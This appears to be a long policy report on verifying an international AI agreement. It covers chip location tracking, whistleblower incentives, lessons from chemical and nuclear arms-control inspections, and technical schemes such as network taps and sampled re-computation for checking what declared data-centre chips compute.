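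Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips and now has software to help locate them. Its Fleet Intelligence program reads data from each server and uses network delays to estimate where the processors are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or how audits will check locations. Those GPUs are a small fraction of the chips in use. Smugglers also have no reason to install the software, so its main value may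 be to show which customers can account for their chips.

### The American bill and China's objections

The US Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The current version would let the department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that chipmakers had argued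 that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure as of November.

If it becomes law, the act would give Washington information about American chips abroad but give Beijing none about chips in the United States, which has far more of them. It also would not cover chips that Huawei makes in China. An agreement between the two countries would need a system that both could check.

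China has already objected to the idea of American-controlled location tracking in chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims that the technology for remotely shutting down chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. It denied the kill switches again when it announced its tracking software that December, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

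The worry about remote disabling is reasonable, because a foreign government that could switch off a country's chips could threaten its companies and armed forces, whether or not they had broken a treaty. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Baker and colleagues urge caution about any verification tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Negotiators could also leave disabling out, since a chip can report its location without anyone being able to shut it down.

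### National intelligence

Governments can also use spies, intercepted communications and access to foreign computer networks. These sources can reveal orders for equipment, instructions to staff or the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above. Unlike interviews or location checks, they need no cooperation from the suspected state.

Governments have detected secret nuclear sites before they began operating, but sometimes only after years of construction. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that others had found out, and the plant wasn't yet operating. In Syria, American officials later said that work on a secret reactor had begun in 2001, but they confirmed what it was only in 2007, with the help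 of photographs from inside, when it was close to completion. A data centre that stayed hidden for six years could finish many training runs in that time.

Intelligence is also hard to use in an international dispute. A government may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source, and other countries remember that American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries in an agreement could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's violations. That could uncover a breach, but the smaller countries would still have to decide whether to believe an accusation made by the accused country's rival.

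### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large AI project needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that an undeclared data centre would also involve builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants. Hiding the site can add to the number, because it often requires specialist contractors.

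In an interview, an inspector asks staff about their work and compares their answers with one another and with the declaration. Liars may contradict each other on details they didn't think to rehearse. The two sides can agree on the permitted questions beforehand to protect secrets. The method misses violations that the interviewees don't know about, and it depends on the state providing the right people. Inspectors can check interviewees' identities against publications and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their position should. If the state sends impostors, more people could reveal the deception.

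A programme has to make it possible for whistleblowers to come forward on their own initiative. Baker and colleagues doubt that ordinary encrypted messages would be enough for employees whose computers or homes may be under surveillance. They propose that relevant staff regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, the employer can't tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether they are true. They could help expose a violation without already knowing about it, for example by noticing that a project they worked on is missing.

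Whistleblowers also need protection after they come forward. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, was abducted by Israeli agents and spent 18 years in prison. A promise of legal protection against retaliation by an employer means little when the employer is the state, so Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum.

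Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. American financial regulators pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement, according to Wasil and colleagues. In May 2026, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate approved the same percentages for people who report chip smuggling, along with a secure reporting site and a ban on retaliation. The bill still needed the House's approval. An AI agreement might impose no fines, so its members would probably have to create a fund for rewards. They could discourage false accusations by paying only when independent evidence confirms a report.

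The benefit of a large workforce depends on how willing each person is to report a violation. Suppose every employee has a 0.5% chance of reporting one in a given year and decides independently. With 287 employees, the chance of at least one report is 76%. With 30, it is 14%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance with 287 employees falls to 13%.

Real employees don't decide independently whether to come forward, because a government can frighten all of them at once. It can also choose loyal people, tell each of them as little as possible and prevent them from travelling. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no important defector reached the West until 1989. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards and protection could overcome a determined effort to keep employees silent. They also expect fewer potential witnesses as AI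 takes over more of the research.

Using several methods raises the chance of finding an undeclared site, but the gain is smaller if they fail for the same reasons. If satellite images, chip accounts and insiders each had a 50% chance of exposing a site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. But all three would have difficulty detecting a small site with few staff and chips bought in small lots. If the methods tend to miss the same sites, the combined chance could be little better than 50%.

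## Inspecting declared sites without exposing secrets

Satellite images and chip records can lead investigators to a building, but someone usually has to go inside to learn what it contains. The host wants inspectors to see enough to clear it of suspicion, but little else. Arms-control treaties therefore have detailed rules on when inspectors arrive, where they may go and what the host may cover.

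### An inspection from notice to report

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which follows an exact timetable. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls challenge inspections the convention's most significant provision. According to the American Chemical Society, inspectors can go to any location in a member state, declared or not.

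1. The accusing state tells the OPCW what it suspects and where. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. The accused state can't refuse.
2. The OPCW gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
3. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides negotiate the exact boundary of the area to inspect.
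4. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection then lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.
5. The team writes a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host can comment on a draft of the final report, which is due within 30 days of the inspection. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the host agree on managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

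### Four models of inspection

| Model | Who inspects | What prompts a visit | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual US-Soviet inspection | The rival's own inspectors | A yearly quota, or a permanent post | Hours, or none at a permanent post |
| IAEA safeguards | International staff | A schedule based on the nuclear material at the site | Usually a day to a week, sometimes less |
| OPCW industry inspection | International staff | Selection from the list of declared plants | Two to five days for most plants |
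| OPCW challenge inspection | International staff | An accusation by another member | 12 hours |

IAEA inspectors rely heavily on equipment that works between visits. If they seal a container of plutonium and later find the seal intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone moved material. At enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the halls at short notice but follow agreed routes to protect the secret design of the centrifuges.

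OPCW industry inspectors check that a chemical plant's work matches its declaration and that the plant isn't making warfare agents. They carried out 200 such inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Sites handling the most dangerous chemicals took about 21 inspector-days each, and ordinary chemical plants took about eight. That November, the agency completed its 500th industry inspection in China, which has hosted more than a tenth of all such inspections (OPCW, 2024). China has therefore long accepted foreign inspectors in commercial plants, though not in its AI data centres.

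### The permanent watch at Votkinsk

For thirteen years starting in 1988, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis of arms-control inspections by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, opens with the Votkinsk case.

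The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the SS-20 missile, but the Votkinsk factory that had assembled it still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The two were so similar that inspectors couldn't tell which one was in a sealed canister. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. The scan would show the missile's length and diameter, so inspectors could identify its type without opening the canister.

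The Americans built an X-ray machine called CargoScan for this purpose. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a missile left the factory in March 1990 while the two sides were arguing over whether the machine was ready. The US secretary of state intervened personally, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint yet under the treaty. Monitoring continued, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when it collapsed over a different Russian missile.

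American monitors also stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they could measure vehicles and look inside them but no longer X-ray them, and they recorded an identifier inscribed on each missile. New START had no permanent monitoring posts. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because the posts were expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

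### Why challenge inspections remain unused

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has been publicly reported since then.

Governments have suspected violations without requesting an inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never asked for one. Governments have preferred to request special missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and other members used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification, in March 2026.

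An accuser risks having to reveal how it learned of the suspect site, strengthening the accused if a search finds nothing, and facing a demand for an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use the procedure when the suspect's patron is a great power.

The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, since any state could face one. But Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons for more than ten years without facing a challenge inspection. Practical obstacles would also slow an inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where an inspection team could enter their country, and for 107 members there was no record of which radio frequencies a team could use.

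For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual patterns of computing trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove the political obstacle but require a very low rate of false alarms. If software checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would trigger 52 needless inspections a year. The two largest AI powers would also have to accept a rule that could send inspectors to their sites without a vote.

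### Why some deals that both sides want are impossible

It may seem that rivals could solve any problem of trust by allowing more inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often can't:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both be better off if they agreed not to do it.
2. Either might gain by arming in secret. The other will agree only if it has a good enough chance of detecting this.
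3. Where satellites and spies can't provide that chance, the suspected state can provide it by opening its sites. With enough access, detection could be close to certain.
4. But inspectors also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race, such as where the host is weak. Beyond some level of access, their government would do better to exploit this knowledge than to keep the deal.
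5. If the access needed for detection is above that level, no inspection rule can satisfy both sides. They continue to arm although both would prefer a deal.

The second step has a mathematical form. In their model, if the value of later payoffs is not discounted, a state has no reason to cheat when

[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which can reward compliance and be withdrawn from a cheat. *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying.

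Suppose *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 5, so *t* must be at least 44%. If the weapon is more valuable and *G* is 90, *t* must be at least 78%. If the host can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance of detection, a deal is possible on the first weapon but not on the second.

If inspections reveal nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the host can safely allow as much access as its rival needs. This suggests that the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare.

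They support the argument with three historical cases. In the 1990s Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden its banned weapons and also protected Saddam. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had reportedly placed spies on the inspection teams. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

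The third case is the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet visits to its own sensitive factories. In the second round, from 1985, it proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

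The INF case is the strongest of the three because the inspection plan changed between the failed talks and the successful ones, though other things changed too, including the Soviet leader. The claim that full access would have prevented the 2003 Iraq war is weaker. Removing Saddam's government had been official American policy since 1998, so proof of disarmament might not have satisfied Washington.

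Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. The second condition is hard to meet after the experience of inspectors in Iraq.

### Three inspections or seven

A rough calculation shows what separated Moscow's offer of three inspections a year from Washington's demand for seven in the 1963 test-ban talks. Suppose that seismologists found 50 events a year that they could not identify, and that inspectors visited some of them at random:

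| Secret tests among the 50 events | Chance that three visits find at least one | Chance that seven visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Even so, neither quota would reliably catch a single test, though either might deter a long series of tests.

Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, expects the argument over a nuclear test ban to recur over AI. Engineers knew that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and called any remaining risk unacceptable. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of building such a cavity and the other traces a test would leave. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way of hiding a training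 run as proof that no agreement can work.

### What the record of past treaties shows

In 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used Uppsala University's database of arms-control agreements to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an international institution did the inspecting in 5%. In treaties with more parties, an international institution did the inspecting in 47% of cases.

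All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring, and all seven that ban concealing things from it, were in two-party treaties. No larger treaty in the data has such a clause, but including one in a wider AI treaty could legally protect satellite monitoring of data centres. The analysis also found that international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

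For the second analysis, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100. Some of their results are:

| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Two at signing | 58.7 |
| New START | Two | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Two at signing | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran and six powers | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | Many | 36.5 |
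| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.4 |

Treaties on the most dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions matter as well as a weapon's danger, since Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them.

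The scores depend on how the researchers combined six features. They gave more weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access than to whether inspectors were independent, though readers can change the weights in an online tool. The low scores should also be read with care, because the Antarctic Treaty scores below the Biological Weapons Convention even though the treaty gives observers free access to every station in Antarctica and the convention has no inspectors.

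Both analyses came out of a two-day research event and cover a small number of treaties. Many of the two-party treaties are between Washington and Moscow, so the data can't show whether strict checks result from having two parties or from that particular relationship. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, not how often inspectors catch cheating.

### What inspectors would see in a data centre

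In the reference case, inspectors would have to confirm that a declared training run was the size the host reported. Each check could reveal something else:

| Question | Evidence | What else it could reveal | Possible limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Serial numbers and a count | How much computing power the state could use in a crisis | Open a random sample of servers |
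| Could they work together on one run? | Network cables and switches | The design of the cluster and its bottlenecks | Measure only the capacity between groups of servers |
| How much did they compute? | Power and usage logs | Breakdowns and the timing of experiments | Report only a total for an agreed period |
| Was the run as described? | Code, data and records of the job | Training methods, or which work is military | Use an automated check that releases only the result |

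Inspectors can see far less of a site if they check a random sample of its servers. Suppose a site declares 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers of eight, but the host has secretly emptied 125 of those servers by moving 1,000 chips to another site. If inspectors open 50 servers chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one that is empty, while 98% of the servers stay closed. Inspectors would need to seal the rooms or watch the exits before revealing which servers they have chosen, so that the host cannot move chips in response.

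Under START I, inspectors could check a covered object only if it was large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. Chips are too small for a size rule to work, but negotiators could base the rule on electrical power instead. A room that can draw at most 50 kilowatts can run only about 35 H100s with their cooling, so inspectors could agree to stay out of it.

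Other parts of the older inspection regimes fit AI less well. A host can safely log off its computers during a chemical inspection, but in a data centre this would hide the evidence. Monitors at a gate could count chips entering and leaving, as they counted missiles at Votkinsk, but they would miss a model sent out over a network cable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable is also too slow, because up to five days can pass between the notice of an inspection and the team's entry. A state with 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the strictest draft treaty, in less than a day. Inspectors could still find the chips, but the model would already exist. For this reason, Daley wants monitoring throughout a run, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use site visits mainly to follow up on what continuous monitoring finds.

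### Who would employ the inspectors

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Their post gives no source for these figures, but the gap is plausible. A hundred inspectors paid $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's entire budget. A large data centre costs far more, so the harder problem may be persuading governments to let an international body pay such salaries.

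Most inspection work wouldn't require top researchers. Technicians can read serial numbers, check seals and compare logs, and a few specialists could examine doubtful cases. At Votkinsk the United States used contractors as well as military staff, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. An AI inspectorate could similarly borrow engineers from companies. But these engineers might take a rival's methods back to their employers, so the host would probably insist on a long break before they returned to the industry.

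An inspectorate also has to keep the people it trains. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service and says this makes it hard to maintain the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW reports that this has noticeably improved its work.

### Whether better analysis helps or hurts

AI can find patterns in monitoring data that human analysts would miss. Daley argues that this helps a monitor detect cheating but also infer more secrets from the same data, so better technology can make agreements harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already made a similar argument about small satellites and AI.

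Daley describes a feedback loop in which a host that fears what software could infer from its data releases less of it. The monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access. Opponents at home use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the host even more fearful. The host must also consider what future software could extract from data the monitor has stored.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the access a monitor needs and the access a host can tolerate. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the monitor needs access of 6 and the host tolerates 5, so there is no deal. Better analysis reduces the monitor's need to 4. A deal is then possible if the host still tolerates 5, but not if its tolerance drops to 3.

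Baker is more hopeful that engineers can find ways to check chips without exposing private data. The sensor at Votkinsk is evidence for his view, because it made access more acceptable by revealing less.

Which of them is right may depend on the kind of data. A weekly yes-or-no answer on whether a site stayed within its declaration contains at most 52 bits of information a year. Hourly usage figures for 2,500 servers are about 22 million readings a year, which could reveal a laboratory's whole schedule. Daley's warning is convincing for detailed logs but much less so for narrow answers. A rival could combine even narrow answers with satellite images and job advertisements, though it can study those images and advertisements without any agreement.

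Narrow answers are useful only if both sides trust the system that produces them. Daley cites an experiment that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He would let the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. But the host could not fully confirm that the monitor had deleted anything, because monitoring data is as easy to copy as a model.

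Daley therefore wants governments, laboratories and chipmakers to test monitoring systems together before negotiations begin, measuring what each system detects and what it leaks. Seismologists and other experts from many countries did similar work for the nuclear test ban over two decades, but AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

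## Checking what declared AI chips are computing

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and examine the cabling, but the machines look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, the inspector needs evidence of what the chips are computing. The owner has to provide it without revealing model weights, training methods or customers' data.

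### Turning a rule into a testable claim

Treaty rules are usually too general to check directly. Negotiators have to turn each one into a claim about particular chips over a particular period:

| Rule | Testable claim | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all training above a threshold | These 20,000 chips did no training from March to May except the declared run | Ruling out other work |
| Deploy only models that have passed safety tests | Every answer from this data centre came from an approved model | Matching each answer to a model |
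| Don't use AI for fraud | None of these answers helped anyone commit fraud | Judging the purpose of an answer |

The parties also have to agree which chips the agreement covers. In the reference case described in the War on the Rocks essay, the threshold applies to computation on "covered chips", so work on any other hardware falls outside the rule.

The problem of completeness also arises inside a declared site. The owner can use a single log to show that some chips ran model M on Tuesday, but has to account for the whole day to show that they ran only model M. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests a simpler claim, that a group of chips did inference but no training. Amodo Design is an engineering firm that develops verification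 tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking declared chips into three questions. Did the chips do the work their owner declared? Did that work follow the rule? Did the chips do anything else on a large scale? All three questions need strong checks, because a cheat will exploit the weakest one.

### Three approaches and six layers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a team of Chinese and Western researchers, proposes sorting the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. In the ordinary sense of these terms, oversight relies on people such as auditors, who examine records and test models. Proof relies on evidence that a sceptic can check by calculation, and infrastructure relies on equipment in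 or around the chips that records what the chips do.

A working system would probably combine all three. For example, a device could record data, a calculation could show whether the data fits the declaration, and people could guard the device and look into any mismatch.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which can also help find undeclared sites. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps between them, and analog sensors combined with re-running some of the work. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

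### Security features inside the chip

Secure boot restricts a chip to system software that carries an approved digital signature. This software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. Baker and colleagues call this signed log a workload certificate. One certificate might show that certain code and data produced a model, and another that this model produced a certain text. If the approved software issues a certificate for every job, the owner can't leave a forbidden job out of the record.

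Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties use each other's data without seeing it. Both encrypt their data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have read and approved. A verifier could supply secret test questions and a developer its secret model. The chip would run the test and reveal only a signed "pass" or "fail". Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using some of the existing technology.

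A more drastic option is to build chips that block work that breaks the rules. This would also limit what hidden chips could do, but it would revive China's objection to remote disabling.

Built-in features give the most direct evidence of what a chip computes. However, researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections in leading companies' chips, and a verifier may not trust the firms that design and make them. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues give the example of four million H100s, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. They therefore also consider separate devices that engineers could add to the chips already in use.

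### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. The data passing between chips during training includes updates to the model's weights, while the main traffic into and out of an inference cluster is requests and answers. A verifier could compare a random sample of this data with what the declared job should produce.

Taps between individual chips would record the most traffic, but to install them engineers would have to redesign advanced networking parts that are proprietary or share a package with the AI chip. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. In either case, the record is of little use unless the owner leaves the data unencrypted or shares the key with whatever system analyses it.

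A tap could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve one simple, open design, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. Physical constraints on the connection would limit how much data a tap can send out.

### Sensors and repeated calculations

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. A verifier can use these measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with the declared work. The verifier might detect hidden work because the declared job took longer than it should have, the chips drew more power than the job required, or the detailed pattern of power use didn't match the job.

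Sensors can't show which program produced the readings, so the verifier also re-runs random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips. If a piece gives the declared result, the work probably took place. The verifier still needs the sensors to tell whether the chips had capacity left for anything else.

Measurement error limits what this method can rule out. At 40% of full speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a verifier can estimate the total only to within 5%, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP could be missing from the declaration. That is small compared with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it is three times the cap of 10^24 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An owner could also blame the gap on inefficient software. To test this excuse, a verifier would need to model how fast the job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

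### One answer's path through a monitored data centre

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for adding verification to existing data centres. It is a working draft, posted online with a request for readers to point out mistakes. The plan can use network taps alone, with samples checked in sealed rooms inside the data centre.

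Take the claim that a group of a few hundred chips ran only model M last Tuesday. One user's question would pass through the system as follows:

1. The question enters through a monitored cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A tap records the traffic in both directions. It can't recognise questions and answers, so it simply groups the data packets.
2. The tap turns each group into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover, which owns the chips, keeps the original data and a list of what it claims each part contains.
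3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, including one that covers this answer, and sends its choice through a cable that carries signals in one direction only.
4. The prover loads the matching data into the sealed room, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
5. Separate computers, trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party, check that the data matches the hash. Each has the answer recalculated with model M.
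6. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a minimal answer leaves the room, such as the chosen hashes with a statement that there was no problem.

The prover sends the hashes before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. It can't replace a forbidden job with a harmless one afterwards, because the new data would not match the hash.

The prover fails the check outright if it can't produce the data behind a hash. If the recalculated answer is different, the prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree, no result leaves the room and investigators have to find out why. A dishonest verifier could deliberately cause disagreements to leak secret information one bit at a time, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults.

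The tap alone would not detect a model trained inside the monitored group if no data about it were sent out. Cankaya would therefore also compare the chips' capacity with the amount of work that left a trace. A verifier could also fill the machines' memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments, so that no hidden model could remain there. This check would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the disks.

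### Why the design avoids mutually trusted chips

If both sides relied on the same chip, each would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals can trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

In his design, each government uses its own computer, built with hardware from suppliers it trusts. The only components both sides must trust are simple ones with no software, such as an optical splitter made by fusing glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Splitters give each side a copy of everything that leaves the sealed room. The prover would therefore see data that its own computer had not produced if the verifier's computer tried to add stolen weights to its report. If the prover's computer issued a false all-clear,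 the verifier's computer would produce a different result, and the all-clear would not leave the room.

Re-running a large model still takes fast AI chips that are too complex to trust in this way. Each side would control its fast chips with a much simpler computer. This computer would send the chips the question but not the prover's answer, then compare the two answers itself. A compromised chip could not copy the prover's answer because it would never receive it.

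In exchange, the data centre would need strict physical security. The parties would have to monitor everyone who enters, the cabling, and any radio or sound signals that could bypass the taps. Cankaya doesn't expect to block every hidden signal, but thinks they can be kept below about a kilobit per second. At that speed, it would take about 250 years to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights. The same channel could still carry roughly 60 tokens of text per second, so the limit protects against model theft much better than against secret questions and answers.

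### How many records to check

A verifier doesn't have to re-run everything. Let *f* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number of records the verifier picks at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being honest, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Records checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
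| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, a verifier needs to sample about 3/*f* records, where *f* is the fraction that are false. The total number of records hardly matters. If 0.1% are false, 3,000 samples are enough whether the data centre produced a million records or 17 billion, the daily output Cankaya assumes for a fleet of 200,000 chips.

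In a larger data centre, however, a state could hide many more forbidden answers within the same percentage. A tenth of a percent of 17 billion answers is 17 million. If the state needed only 1,000 forbidden answers on a given day, a verifier who checked 3,000 records would have a 0.02% chance of finding one. The verifier would have to check about 50 million records for a 95% chance.

Sampling works better for detecting large training runs. Suppose the records account for all of the chips' time, and each represents the same amount of computing. Over 90 days, 200,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.16% of the total. With 3,000 samples, the chance of detecting it is 99%. If the state had a million chips, the same run would be only 0.03% of the total, and the chance would fall to 62%.

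The formula assumes that the taps capture all the relevant traffic, that the prover can't predict which records will be sampled, and that a re-run always exposes a false record. If forbidden work bypasses the taps, *f* is zero among the captured records, and no amount of sampling will find that work. If a re-run exposed a false record only half the time, the 95% in the table would drop to 78%.

Harmless errors can also cause false alarms. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to reproduce, an audit of 3,000 honest records would raise at least one false alarm 95% of the time. To keep that chance at 5%, at most about one honest record in 58,000 could fail. How the parties should respond to an ambiguous alarm is partly a political question, but engineers can make such alarms rarer by making re-runs more exact.

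### Reproducing a model's answer

The same model can give slightly different results on different machines because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change the model's next word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

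One solution is to record the order of operations and repeat it. Cankaya (2026) reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with software that reproduced the chip's calculations exactly without needing the same type of chip. He found that only one of the details the prover would have to record, the number of requests handled together, changes during normal operation. Another method, Verde, enforces a fixed order and uses 32-bit arithmetic to get identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chips.

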